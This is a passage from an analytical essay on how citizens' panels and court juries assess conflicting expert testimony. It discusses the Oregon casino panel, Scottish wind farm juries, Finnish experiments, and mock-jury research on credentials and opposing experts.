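On the casino panel, each side brought an economist. By the second day members had noticed that the two were "essentially saying different things". The dispute was partly about whether a private casino would attract new money or take it from the tribal casinos. One member wanted clarification from the tribes' economist, and others asked what documents supported the figures and wanted to see the research. When another complained that everybody had a different number and asked which ones were reliable, a fellow member replied that the figures were a "SWAG", short for "a scientific wild-assed guess".

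The documents members wanted couldn't have settled the matter as the tribal agreement had. Members could have learned from a study how an economist reached a forecast, but they would still have had to judge whether its assumptions suited Oregon.

The panel members then had to decide what to tell voters. A draft finding said that private casinos "would" reduce the tribal casinos' gaming revenue and harm the communities that depended on it. One member argued that the panel had received conflicting and ambiguous information, and had no evidence to support "would". The full panel voted to write "could" instead, over the objections of advocates from a tribal casino. Members also made the economists' disagreement their first key finding.

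The members who opposed the measure were less cautious in their own section of the page, where 17 of them wrote that Measure 82 "will" reduce tribal casinos' revenue. Twenty members had agreed to say "could", so at least 13 must have endorsed both sentences. The two are logically compatible, but members had chosen "could" because they thought the evidence didn't support anything stronger.

They could have told voters more without choosing between the economists. Under the measure, the state lottery would receive 25 cents of every dollar private casinos earned. It already received about 65 cents of every dollar from video lottery terminals, the gambling machines in local businesses. Members published these two figures but didn't combine them. Suppose that a share s of the casinos' revenue came from people who would otherwise have used the terminals. For each dollar the casinos earned, the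 lottery's income would change by:

0.25 − 0.65 × s

This is zero when s is about 0.38, so the lottery would gain if less than 38% of the casinos' revenue came from the terminals, and lose if more did. One member came close to this calculation, saying that casinos would have to earn 2.5 times what the terminals lost, but worried that this assumed straight substitution and brought in "economic theory". The formula leaves out jobs, other taxes and the tribes, and it doesn't give the value of s. But s is the number the two economists should have had to defend, and a background presenter might have known what happened to similar machines when casinos opened in other states.

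The disagreement left few members undecided about how to vote. At the end of the week, Knobloch and colleagues asked the 24 members what their positions had been at the start and what they were now. Twelve remembered starting undecided, and only two still were. Eighteen said they had definitely learned enough to make a good decision, five said they probably had, and one was unsure. Members can reasonably vote with confidence while the economics remains unsettled, because other reasons may be decisive. But their confidence in their decision is weak evidence of how well they had judged the economists.

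### Checks on the statements' accuracy

Knobloch and colleagues checked the published statements from 2010 and 2012 and found "no obvious factual errors or misleading sentences". Gastil and colleagues assessed the statements from all nine panels held between 2010 and 2014. Most of the claims were accurate and verifiable, and a few statements each contained one minor error. This is a good record for laypeople writing under time pressure about sentencing, taxes and GM crops while advocates on both sides tried to influence them.

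The checks were only partly independent. University researchers carried them out, not the organisers, but Healthy Democracy's staff and Ned Crosby, the founder of the American citizens' jury, commented on the design and analysis. The 2015 report was for the Democracy Fund, a foundation that had also given Healthy Democracy money to expand the CIR. None of this suggests that the researchers ignored errors, but a check by people with no connection to the project would carry more weight.

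A larger limitation is that cautious statements are easy to get right. "Economists disagree" is accurate whenever two economists disagree, and saying that something "could" happen is accurate for almost anything possible. A panel can therefore score well for accuracy by avoiding questions it might get wrong. The researchers' finding is evidence that members reported facts carefully and didn't simply repeat campaign slogans, but not that they can pick the better of two forecasts.

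One sentence in the casino statement also looks doubtful. A member had asked a doctor whether any research supported the claim that access to casinos increases problem gambling, and the doctor didn't know of any. The member told the other panelists that nobody had met the burden of proof, but most of them weren't persuaded. The seven members who supported the measure nevertheless wrote that research "has shown" that a casino doesn't in itself increase gambling behaviour. The doctor's answer is much weaker support for that claim than a study that found no effect. The advocates may have supplied such a study without Rountree mentioning it, but if the seven members had only the doctor's answer, their sentence was misleading.

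The panels' votes are even less useful as a check. In 2014 one panel in Oregon and another in Colorado considered whether food companies should have to label GM ingredients. The Oregon panel opposed its measure by 11 votes to 9, and the Colorado panel supported its own by 11 to 9. The measures and witnesses weren't identical, and the question was partly one of values, but a difference of two members was enough to give voters in the two states opposite advice.

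### Three juries on wind farms

The Scottish juries of 2013 and 2014 also heard opposing witnesses, but they had less time and a different task. Each jury met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart, to agree on principles for deciding about wind farms. Forty-seven people took part across three towns. Coldstream had no wind farm nearby, Helensburgh had a proposed one, and Aberfeldy had two large ones. A polling company recruited the jurors in the street and at their homes without telling them the topic, which should have reduced the self-selection that was a problem for the South Australian jury.

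On the first Saturday, jurors heard a neutral introduction to energy and climate change, followed by two sessions in which one witness spoke for wind power and another against it. The jurors then prepared questions in small groups. Witnesses answered leftover questions in writing before the second Saturday, when the jurors discussed the evidence without the witnesses. Two of the organisers stayed to look things up in the witnesses' presentations and a handbook.

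A stewarding board had drawn up the list of possible witnesses, but few were willing to appear. The organisers approached 25 people to get seven, and had to use a member of the stewarding board as one of the seven because they could find nobody else. All seven were men. The three who spoke for wind power worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body, so jurors could easily see their interest. Some jurors and some other witnesses also doubted that the neutral speaker was impartial.

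The organisers told witnesses to keep their material simple and asked for their slides in advance, but none of the witnesses sent any. Witnesses weren't explicitly asked to give references, few provided links to further material, and some made claims without supporting them. A juror who wanted to apply the Oregon standard would often have had nothing to check. In interviews afterwards, the witnesses tended to describe their own evidence as sound and their opponents' as unreliable, and several doubted that the jurors could judge the evidence.

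*Experts and evidence in public decision making* (Roberts and Lightbody, 2017) reviewed these juries alongside nine other projects on energy and the environment. It found that conflicting evidence puzzled participants and could distract them from their task. The Scottish jurors responded by asking for "facts" and "truth". Roberts and Lightbody, who had both worked on the Scottish project, report that jurors responded strongly to anecdotes and emotionally compelling stories, but also that jurors concentrate on factual knowledge rather than emotional reactions. Both may be true, since a juror can ask factual questions and still remember the most moving story, but the two findings support different views of how well jurors judge evidence.

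Transcripts of the second Saturday show that jurors' approach varied by topic. On health and the environment, they often deferred to scientists or asked for clear, unbiased information without discussing how they would recognise it. One Aberfeldy group tried to work out whether wind farms made people living nearby ill. They concluded that it was "not proven", a verdict then available in Scottish criminal courts, but couldn't say much about what would prove it.

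Jurors were more demanding about money. They asked what developers had paid for land, who received the profits and whether tourism would suffer. A Helensburgh group wanted household bills to show how much of the cost came from wind power. Others said accountants could make figures mean anything. The jurors were comparing experts' claims with things they knew, such as their own bills and the local economy.

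Local knowledge is one likely reason for the difference, but the hearings may also have contributed. Opponents of wind farms had presented evidence of harm to health and wildlife, while supporters said little about local harms. Jurors had also asked more questions about economics and decision-making on the first Saturday. So they were more critical on a subject where they had relevant experience and had heard a fuller argument between the witnesses. These influences can't be separated using the transcripts, which don't cover the first Saturday, when jurors questioned the witnesses directly.

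### Whether opposing witnesses raise the standard of proof

Rountree concludes from the Oregon recordings that adversarial hearings raised members' standards, because a statistic or an expert was no longer enough when the other side had one too. But he also thinks that members often couldn't settle questions of fact, and that their preference for concrete evidence may have led them away from complicated questions about cause and effect.

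The first conclusion is plausible, and the Scottish jurors' tougher treatment of economic claims fits it. But neither project included a panel that heard only one side, so there is no baseline. The Oregon members had also spent part of Monday learning to assess evidence before they heard the two sides argue. Asking for documents can reflect better judgement, but it can also come from a general scepticism towards all the experts, which researchers have looked for in mock juries.

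The second conclusion holds for the casino panel but not for every Oregon panel. In 2010, 21 of 24 members of one panel agreed that mandatory minimum sentences had "not proven" a significant deterrent to sex crimes or driving while intoxicated. Three members wrote the opposite about violent crime, so the evidence was in dispute. On another panel that year, 21 of 24 agreed that medical marijuana had recognised benefits for many serious conditions. Members reached both of these findings about cause and effect after hearing from advocates on both sides.

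This may be because, as Rountree says of the casino panel, members sometimes set a standard that could have resolved a dispute but had too little research to apply it to. Researchers have studied sentencing and medical marijuana in many places, but nobody could have studied the effects of private casinos in Oregon, which had none. If that is the reason, a panel should do better on disputes with a large body of published research, provided someone brings it to the hearing. Two findings from published statements can't establish this, since the statements don't record how members arrived at the findings.

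The sentencing panel assigned a burden of proof, which the casino panel mostly didn't do. By writing "not proven", its members put that burden on those who claimed a deterrent effect. This lets a panel reach a finding when the evidence is incomplete, but the finding depends on which side bears the burden. If the panel had asked opponents to prove that longer sentences don't deter anyone, it might have written "not proven" about that as well.

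### Who gains when a panel leaves a question open

The 17 panel members who opposed Measure 82 wrote that changing the constitution with "no clear economic benefit" wasn't worth the possible harm to citizens. Anyone who reasons this way leaves things as they are when in doubt, so the measure's supporters had to establish that casinos would benefit Oregon. Its opponents could succeed by keeping the benefit unclear, without having to disprove it.

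This gives a party that prefers the status quo an easy strategy. Suppose a government proposes to ban a pesticide, and 48 of the 50 toxicologists who have studied it think it harms farm workers. The manufacturer can send one of the other two to dispute the main estimate and offer a different one, without having to persuade the panel that the pesticide is safe. Organisers who want balance invite one toxicologist from each side. Members can't verify either estimate, so they accurately report that toxicologists disagree, and recommend waiting for better evidence. Rountree raises a similar worry about mercenary or outlying experts who manufacture a controversy. He doesn't accuse either casino economist of doing so, and the tribal advocates wanted members to sound more certain about their losses.

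Verifiability offers little defence here, because it is easy to verify that experts disagree. Members would do better to ask how many specialists hold each view, a question Anderson recommends and Cheng wants jurors to answer. They could put it to a background presenter whom neither side had chosen, and they could also question both experts together. Roberts and Lightbody found that in several projects, having witnesses answer as a panel helped jurors find the source of a conflict. Experts find it harder to rely on doubt alone when they have to say which assumption produces a different estimate and what evidence would change it.

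A panel is sometimes right to call a question unresolved. If well-informed specialists with no stake in the outcome also disagree, or if the answer depends on a number that nobody has measured, picking a winner would give voters false confidence. The long-run effect of private casinos on Oregon's economy was probably such a question, because it depended on how many casinos opened, where they were, and how many visitors came from other states.

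The verdict should be tentative only about what is in doubt, though. If one economist had predicted that the tribes would lose 10% of their gaming revenue and the other had predicted 40%, both would have expected a loss, and "could" would have been too weak. Rountree doesn't give the two forecasts, so we can't tell whether this happened. Nobody could compare them with the results either, because 71% of voters rejected the measure.

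## Experiments on expert influence and on how panels' findings reach the public

The Oregon and Scottish projects had no comparison group to show how much the testimony changed their members' views. Leino, Kulha and colleagues built a comparison into a Finnish panel on COVID-19 restrictions (*Expert hearings in mini-publics*, 2022). Half the panel heard two health experts on Saturday and two legal and social experts on Sunday, and the other half heard them in the opposite order.

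### The Finnish panel on COVID-19

The researchers sent postcards to 6,000 randomly chosen residents of Finland, offering €75 for taking part. Only 261 people filled in the recruitment survey, and 70 completed the weekend of 13 and 14 March 2021, meeting on Zoom for about four hours a day. They resembled the population in sex and roughly in age, but 64% were highly educated, compared with 23% of Finns.

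The legal and social experts were a professor of public law, who had advised on Finland's pandemic legislation, and a sociologist who studied the pandemic's effects on welfare and mental health. The health experts were the doctor in charge of one city's response and an epidemiologist. Members watched short videos about the experts' credentials and wrote questions in groups of six to eight. Facilitators read the questions out, each expert had about two minutes to answer, and members discussed the answers after lunch. There were no lectures, and members received no briefing papers.

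The researchers had three hypotheses. They expected health experts to make members more supportive of restrictions, and legal and social experts to make them more critical. They also expected whichever pair a group heard first to have the stronger effect, because early speakers might set the terms of the whole discussion. Members answered the same questions in February and at the end of each day. Their average answers changed as follows, with Saturday's figures showing the change since February:

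| Question (scale) | Group A, Saturday: legal and social experts | Group A, Sunday: health experts | Group B, Saturday: health experts | Group B, Sunday: legal and social experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment should rest on clear restrictions and orders, not recommendations (1 to 5) | +0.11 | +0.03 | +0.46 | −0.63 |
| The government has unnecessarily violated basic rights (1 to 5) | +0.20 | −0.09 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
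| Protecting hospitals and preventing cases matters most, despite the costs (1 to 5) | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.17 | +0.12 |
| Support for five specific restrictions (0 to 50) | +2.40 | +0.34 | +1.74 | +0.66 |

Only Group B's two changes in the top row are statistically significant at the 5% level. Its members became keener on binding orders after hearing the health experts, then changed back after hearing the lawyer and the sociologist. By Sunday evening, support for the five restrictions had risen by similar amounts in both groups (2.74 points in A and 2.40 in B), so there was no sign that speaking first gave experts a lasting advantage. Leino, Kulha and colleagues conclude that neither the experts' field nor their order had a systematic effect, and that experts aren't particularly likely to dominate this kind of hearing.

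The answers to the question about binding orders are weak evidence of expert influence. They moved in the predicted direction on both days, and on Sunday the two groups' changes differed by 0.66 points. Based on the published standard errors, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But with four questions on each of two days, at least one such gap would appear by chance about one time in six, if the comparisons were independent.

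The overall rise in support for restrictions probably had little to do with the experts. The panel's average went from 36.2 to 38.8 on the 50-point scale. To track opinion outside the panel, the researchers surveyed another 131 Finns in mid-March, who averaged 38.9. People who had answered the February survey but didn't join the panel had averaged 36.1. Infections were increasing, so the panel's members may have been responding to the same news as everyone else.

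Members also judged ten statements about the disease and the restrictions as true or false and said how certain they were, which gave each member a score out of 40. The average was already 32.1 in February, and it rose by 0.7, which isn't significant at the 5% level. Group B gained 1.26 points and Group A 0.12, but with 35 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

After each day, members rated the experts' answers on six qualities, such as how convincing and well-founded they were. Both groups gave higher ratings on Sunday, whichever pair they had heard that day. Members may have learned to ask better questions, or the experts may have got used to answering them. Either way, a panel that hears one expert on Saturday and a rival on Sunday could prefer the second for reasons unrelated to who is right. Hearing both experts in the same session would reduce this risk.

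### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

The restrictions scale gives the clearest picture of what so small an experiment could detect. The standard errors of the two groups' changes on Saturday, which measure how much those averages would vary from sample to sample, were 1.26 and 1.51. The standard error of the difference between the groups is therefore:

√(1.26² + 1.51²) ≈ 1.97

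For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 5.5 points here. That is equivalent to each member rating all five restrictions about one point higher on a ten-point scale, roughly twice as far as the panel moved over the whole period. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 2.5 points, the researchers would have needed about 170 people in each group.

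Even this is optimistic, because it treats the 70 members as independent. Everyone in a group heard the same answers to the same questions, and the researchers tried each order with only one group. If one expert had handled a question badly on Saturday, that could have affected all 35 people in the group.

The experts were also moderate. The lawyer and the sociologist were more critical of strict, mandatory measures, and the health experts worried more about people not following the rules, but both pairs said that Finland had done relatively well. Members tended to ask each pair about different things. For example, Group B asked the health experts whether a possible curfew had a medical and statistical basis, and asked the lawyer and the sociologist on what basis the government would enforce one and whether that would treat people unequally. A member could accept both sets of answers, so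 the experiment tested whether hearing about one side of a problem changes people's priorities. It provides little evidence of how people respond when experts contradict each other on a matter of fact.

### Separating information from discussion

Panel members read, listen and talk, and any of these might change their beliefs. Leino, Kulha and colleagues cite earlier research that treats the information stage as the most influential, which agrees with what Roberts and colleagues reported. An experiment in Turku, Finland, in November 2006 gives some evidence about what discussion adds. Its 135 participants considered whether Finland should build a sixth nuclear power plant.

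Participants took a quiz, read briefing material and questioned two speakers on each side (Grönlund, Setälä and Herne 2008, *Deliberation and Civic Virtue*). A conservative member of parliament and a nuclear company's communications director spoke in favour of the plant, and a Green member of parliament and a representative of a conservation association spoke against it. Each participant then spent three hours in one of 12 small groups, which were randomly assigned. The experiment compared two ways of deciding (Setälä, Grönlund and Herne 2010, *Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power*). Six groups voted by secret ballot, while the other six had to write a common statement, though they didn't have to agree on the plant itself.

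When participants repeated the quiz at the end of the day, they got an average of 1.24 more answers right on the six questions the briefing covered. This shows mainly that people remember some of what they read a few hours earlier. The briefing did not answer four other questions about energy, and on these the groups that wrote statements improved more than the groups that voted. Both kinds of group had read and heard the same things, so writing a joint text may have led members to share more of what they knew or remembered.

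Grönlund and colleagues tested whether each kind of group had improved, which is a weaker check than testing whether one improved more than the other. They also accept that they can't fully separate the effect of information from that of discussion, since they gave the quiz only at the beginning and end of the day. A third quiz just after the hearing would have helped to separate the two effects.

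Participants who held the minority view in their group learned as much as those in the majority, and the researchers found no sign of group pressure. But participants felt slightly less able to understand politics afterwards, probably because the day had shown them how complicated the subject was. This loss of confidence may be a sensible response to hearing a good case for each side.

### A randomised trial on prostate cancer screening

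Doctors screen for prostate cancer by measuring a protein called prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood. Two large trials had given conflicting evidence on whether this saves lives. A European trial found fewer deaths from the disease. An American one found no benefit, possibly because many men in its comparison group had the test anyway. Screening also finds cancers that would never have caused symptoms, and some men then have harmful treatment they don't need.

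Thomas, Glasziou and colleagues recruited 26 men aged 50 to 70 on Australia's Gold Coast for *Deliberative democracy and cancer screening consent* (2014). They randomly assigned 12 to a two-day citizens' jury and gave factsheets to the other 14. The jurors became 0.6 standard deviations less inclined to have the screening test than the men given factsheets, and the difference lasted at least three months. The jurors also correctly identified how accurate the test is and considered themselves much better informed.

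The result on the test's accuracy is the most useful for assessing panels, since it concerns a fact that researchers could check. Whether the jurors were right to become less interested in screening depends partly on their values, since a man who fears cancer more than incontinence could know the evidence perfectly and still want the test.

The trial had only 12 men in one group and 14 in the other, so a simple comparison would be more likely to miss than detect an effect smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations. The result on men's intentions was only just significant. Men on the jury also spent two days on the subject, while the control group received only factsheets, so the trial can't show whether the experts, the discussion or the extra time made the difference. Having a control group watch recordings of the same experts alone at home would have answered part of that question.

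The jury also had to advise the government. Rychetnik, Doust and Thomas report that it reached a unanimous verdict on government programmes and recommended helping family doctors give patients better and more consistent information. Yet about half the jurors said they would still consider having the test, so a jury can reach a unanimous verdict even when its members draw different personal conclusions from the same evidence.

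### What limits experts' influence

Experiments on real panels are rare, so most of what researchers know about experts' influence comes from case studies. Newig's *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens’ Assemblies?* reviews 92 empirical studies of assemblies and other mini-publics. It is a conference paper. The European Consortium for Political Research posts the abstract on its website and directs participants to its event app for the full text. The abstract gives conclusions without effect sizes or the number of studies supporting each one.

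Newig finds substantial evidence that experts influence both what members discuss and what they recommend. He identifies several routes:

- **Framing:** experts affect which aspects of a problem seem important.
- **Deference:** members accept a claim because of the speaker's authority.
- **Unequal information:** experts know things that members don't, including what they have left out.
- **Agenda-setting:** experts affect which subjects the panel takes up, as the study of Irish transcripts also suggested.
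- **Facilitation:** facilitators stand between the experts and the members, and can affect how members receive the evidence.

These effects are strongest when time is short, the subject is highly technical, or the organisers choose experts from a narrow range or without explaining how. Newig says that members consistently show they can reinterpret expert knowledge and reach independent judgements when they have plenty of time, competing experts, neutral facilitators and protection for their autonomy.

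The Finnish COVID-19 panel met only some of these conditions. It lasted about eight hours, but members wrote their own questions and heard experts from different fields. If the panel really did limit the experts' influence, Newig's account can explain why, but it could have explained strong influence nearly as well by the short timetable. To find out which conditions matter, researchers would have to vary them one at a time. Newig's *Scientific Expertise in Citizen Assemblies*, a related conference abstract, notes a lack of comparative studies across political and cultural contexts.

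Independence is also a doubtful measure of good judgement, since a member can show it by rejecting a careful epidemiologist in favour of a theory from the internet. A member who accepts her testimony may be deferring blindly or may have good reasons to trust her. Studies of influence can show whether a panel simply adopts its experts' views, but not whether its members judged well.

### What voters learn from a panel's statement

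Most people never sit on a mini-public, so a panel's effect on public knowledge depends on whether outsiders learn from what it writes. The best evidence comes from the CIR, whose statements Oregon mails to voters. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) combines survey experiments on 13 panels held between 2010 and 2018 in Oregon and four other states. The experiments surveyed 10,872 registered voters in the month before an election.

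Researchers randomly assigned some voters to read the panel's statement, while the others read the official voter guide or nothing. Everyone then judged factual claims about the ballot measure as true or false and said how confident they were, which gave each answer a score from −2 (confident and wrong) to +2 (confident and right).

Readers of the statement did modestly better. Among white respondents, readers gave answers that were both correct and confident about 10 percentage points more often than non-readers. The difference was about 7 points among Hispanic respondents, and Asian and Black respondents also gained slightly less than white respondents. People with less education or less interest in politics gained about as much as others, although Ársælsson and Gastil had expected them to gain less. An earlier analysis of the pooled data had found that Democrats and Republicans improved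 equally.

Ársælsson and Gastil found that neither people's faith in public discussion nor their prior knowledge explained the ethnic differences. They suggest that members of ethnic minorities may doubt that a panel of 20 to 24 people in a mostly white state has considered their concerns. Women, who make up about half of each panel, gained as much as men. Their explanation for the ethnic differences is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that it needs a direct test.

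The researchers took their questions from the panels' own statements, so the experiments measure how well voters absorb what a panel tells them. This is a good measure of knowledge as long as the panel is right. Suppose the researchers had asked about the Oregon panel's poorly supported finding that the tax rebate doesn't affect business decisions. Voters who read and believed the finding would have scored higher, whether or not it was true. Most of the gains are probably real, since Gastil and colleagues found few errors in the statements they checked. But if a panel did pick the wrong expert, voters could learn the mistake from its statement just as easily.

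Another question is whether readers respond to a panel's facts or trust its judgement. Before a local referendum in Finland on merging municipalities, researchers sent a citizens' jury's statement to one group of voters and surveyed another group that hadn't read it. University of Turku's *An increase in knowledge changed voting intentions in the referendum* reports that readers knew more and trusted the jury more. Among those who had been unsure, a larger share now planned to vote against the merger than for it. The gain in knowledge was associated with changes in voting intentions, while the increase in trust had little effect. This suggests that voters used the information rather than deferring to the jury. However, people who learned more may have differed from the rest in other ways, because the researchers randomised only who read the statement.

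### When people read about a panel in the news

Few places mail a panel's findings to every voter, so people elsewhere mostly hear about panels from journalists, if at all. *Mini-Public's Statements and Media as Transmitters of Deliberative Judgments* (Leino, Jäske and Setälä, 2025) describes press coverage of the G1000, a large citizens' forum in Belgium. Reporters wrote about its early stages in detail, including its fundraising and the quality of its sandwiches, but lost interest towards the end.

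Their own experiment was about a 2022 citizens' jury on forests and climate change in Finnish Lapland. The 33 jurors wrote a statement with background facts, key problems and ten recommendations, including limits on felling young forests and an annual logging quota. Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, published a story that focused on three concrete proposals and left out the background. About four months after the jury met, the researchers randomly assigned residents to read the statement, the news story or neither, and analysed the answers of 851 people.

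| Measure | Read the statement | Read the news story | Read neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to all nine factual questions | 43% | 38% | 38% |
| Knew that the state doesn't own only about 30% of Lapland's forests | 51% | 24% | 21% |
| Knew that Lapland has no annual logging quota | 42% | 40% | 28% |
| Knew that young, undergrown forests aren't the best carbon stores | 37% | 23% | 31% |
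| Favourable view of current forest policy (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

The statement improved people's knowledge by an average of five percentage points, but more than half of the overall gain came from the question about state ownership. The researchers say the statement didn't contain the answer to that question, so it is unclear why reading it helped so much. The statement did answer the question of who is responsible for zoning that affects forests, yet its readers did no better on that question than anyone else. The average gain is therefore less convincing than it first appears.

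Readers of the news story learned that Lapland has no logging quota, since it reported that the jury wanted one. But 20% of them were certain that young forests are the best carbon stores, compared with 10% of those who read neither text. The headline said that the jury wanted to limit the felling of young forests, and some readers probably guessed the wrong reason. Readers of the story, which mentioned that forestry professionals shared some of the jury's criticisms, also viewed current forest policy more negatively. Neither text changed how much weight people thought forest policy should give to the climate.

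Leino, Jäske and Setälä suggest that organisers involve journalists when designing a panel, and that panels write summaries reporters can easily use. Their experiment can't show whether either would work, because the news story differed from the statement in source, length and content. Researchers could add a group that reads a one-page summary written by the jurors. If that group learned as much as readers of the full statement, the news story's poor results would have more to do with what Yle chose to report than with the story's length.

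## What court juries do with opposing expert witnesses

The experiments on mini-publics measured whether members learned facts or changed their minds, but the researchers seldom knew which expert the members ought to have believed. Psychologists who study court juries can decide this in advance by running mock trials, in which people act as jurors in an invented case and the researcher writes the testimony. She can give an expert a sound study in one version and a flawed study in another, keep everything else the same, and see whether jurors trust the expert less when the study is flawed. Nobody could do this in a real citizens' assembly without misleading people whose recommendations count.

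Real trials rarely allow such a check. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025), a review of the research, begins with the lawsuits over Roundup, a weed killer that users say gave them non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a type of cancer. Some juries found for the users and others for the manufacturer, Monsanto. After one user won, the judge wrote that there was credible evidence on both sides of the scientific debate.

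### Judges as a yardstick

Nobody knows the right verdict in most trials, so researchers have asked the presiding judges what they would have decided. In the best-known study, by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, judges agreed with juries in 78% of criminal trials and the same share of civil ones. When they disagreed in criminal trials, the jury had usually acquitted someone the judge would have convicted.

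How accurate juries must be to produce that figure depends on how judges and juries go wrong. Suppose each is right with probability p and they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.78

This gives p ≈ 0.87, which would be a good record. But the judge and the jury hear the same witnesses, so the same misleading testimony can fool both. Suppose this happens in 30% of trials and they err independently in the rest. Then each could be right in only about 56% of all trials, and they would still agree 78% of the time.

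Hans reports that judges and juries disagree about as often in simple trials as in complex ones, and she infers that juries' misunderstanding of the evidence isn't the main cause. That inference is safest where judges understand the evidence well themselves, and they often don't understand scientific evidence. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera describes an experiment in which she and Bradley McAuliff asked judges whether they would admit a psychologist's study of workplace harassment. Some judges read about a valid study and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The quality of the study made no difference to their decisions. Agreement between judges and juries is therefore reassuring about how juries handle ordinary evidence, but much less so about how they handle science.

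### Experts in real jury rooms

Arizona lets jurors put written questions to witnesses. Shari Seidman Diamond and her colleagues studied 50 civil juries there, partly through videotapes of their deliberations. The jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only about 15 (5.8%) concerned the expert's credentials or experience, while a third were about what had caused the injury or loss. During deliberations, the jurors who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

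This is good evidence that jurors try to understand what experts say and don't just look at their qualifications. It's weaker evidence that they succeed, because a juror can ask an intelligent question about causation and still misunderstand the answer.

Hans recounts that Richard Lempert assessed the verdicts in 13 complex trials that scholars or journalists had examined closely, and rated 11 of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible. He blamed the worst results largely on lawyers and judges. In one trial, several people with asbestosis, a lung disease, sued together. Their expert testified that the disease gets progressively worse, and the defence called nobody to explain that its course varies. The jurors awarded damages on the assumption that every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest one. Like these jurors, the Oregon panels depended on the opposing side to supply missing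 facts.

### Credentials and technical language

Jurors may rely more on credentials when they can't follow the testimony. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) tested this with 54 mock jurors, who watched a video of a man suing his employer. He claimed chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer, and one scientist testified for each side.

The researchers varied only the plaintiff's expert. He had either prestigious degrees and 45 published articles or a more modest record, and he used either plain or technical language. In the plain version, he said that PCBs had caused liver disease in animals. In the technical version, he said "hepatomegaly" and "hepatomegalocytosis". The defence's expert always had impressive credentials and always used technical language.

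| Plaintiff's expert | Found for the plaintiff | Average estimate that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, impressive credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, impressive credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Cooper and colleagues conclude that credentials mattered only when the testimony was hard to understand. The estimates in the last column support this fairly well, but the verdicts support it much less strongly than the paper claims. The percentages for the first two groups represent about 11 of 12 people and 10 of 16. A gap of that size would arise by chance about 18% of the time, while the paper reports 0.1%.

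The jurors in the first row also saw two experts with equally impressive credentials, and nearly all of them sided with the plaintiff's expert, so credentials can't explain that choice. The experiment also doesn't show that credentials misled anyone, because the plaintiff's expert made the same argument in every version. It may be sensible for people who can't follow a biochemist's testimony to consider where he works. But an expert with a weak argument and a strong CV could gain by being hard to understand, which is a good reason for mini-publics to insist on plain language. The mock jurors heard no cross-examination and gave their verdicts without discussion, so the effect might be smaller or larger in a real jury.

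### Sensitivity and scepticism

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to keep unreliable science out of their courtrooms. It expected cross-examination and contrary evidence to protect the jury from any that got through. Much of the research since then has tested whether these safeguards work.

Jurors often need help spotting flaws in an expert's research. *I Spy with My Little Eye (2010)* reports an experiment in which 223 people eligible for jury service read about a child abuse trial. The defence's expert described his own study of children's memory. Readers rated the study lower if it had no control group, meaning no comparison with children who hadn't received the treatment. They did not rate it lower when a second difference between the groups could have explained the result, or when the experimenter's expectations could have influenced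 the children. In other experiments that Kovera describes, jurors missed even the lack of a control group.

An opposing expert could make jurors more sensitive to the quality of evidence or only more sceptical of it, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose 70% of jurors believe an expert whether his study is sound or flawed. If a rebuttal lowers belief in the flawed study to 40% but leaves belief in the sound one at 70%, jurors have become sensitive to quality. If it lowers belief in both to 50%, they have only become more sceptical, and more of them reject good evidence as well as bad. A researcher who tests only the flawed study will see belief fall in either case and may think the rebuttal has worked.

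In an experiment published in 2008, Lora Levett and Kovera had community members read a written trial in which the defence's expert relied on either high-quality or low-quality research. Some also read testimony from an opposing expert for the prosecution. According to Hans, participants recognised that one study was better than the other, but the opposing expert made them more sceptical of expert testimony even when the defence's research was good. The opposing testimony increased guilty verdicts whether the defence's research was sound or flawed, and whether or not the opposing expert had criticised its methods.

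*Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) describes three more studies, using material on sexual harassment, children's suggestibility and murder. A traditional opposing expert again led to general scepticism. Levett also tried several changes meant to help jurors use the rebuttal, but the results were inconclusive.

Jurors can reasonably lose some confidence when experts disagree, since the science may be unsettled. In court, though, disagreement is often a poor sign of that, because a party with enough money can usually find someone to contradict almost any study. Suppose lawyers can find an opposing expert for every flawed study and for 95% of sound ones. The presence of an opposing expert should then lower the odds that a study is sound by only 5%, so a juror who was 70% confident in it should still be about 69% confident. What the expert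 says may deserve much more weight, but the juror has to understand the criticism to judge how much.

Some results are more encouraging. The Association for Psychological Science essay describes a 2015 experiment by Angela Jones and Kovera in which the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in the study and explain why they undermined its conclusions. This made jurors more sensitive to quality. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett found that a defence expert could neutralise the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by saying that the print was too poor to judge or that it excluded the defendant. An expert who talked about the method's error rates was less effective. Hans contrasts this experiment with Levett and Kovera's, but the two results may be compatible, because an expert who helps jurors discount bad fingerprint evidence still does harm if they would discount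 a clear print just as readily.

### When a lawyer points out the flaw

Most of these experiments tested people who decided alone. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) gave a similar PCB case to 192 students, who deliberated in 32 juries of six. One expert presented a strong study of rats, with a control group, realistic doses and peer review. The other presented a weak study that lacked all three. The two experts had similar credentials, fees and histories of testifying, and the researchers varied which side had the stronger science.

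Every jury heard lawyers attack both experts over their qualifications and pay. Half the juries also heard a lawyer explain what was wrong with the weak study. Jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after they deliberated:

| Cross-examination of the weak expert | Expert | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included the flaws in his study | Strong | 4.52 | 5.07 |
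| | Weak | 4.45 | 3.52 |
| Covered only his background and pay | Strong | 4.64 | 4.76 |
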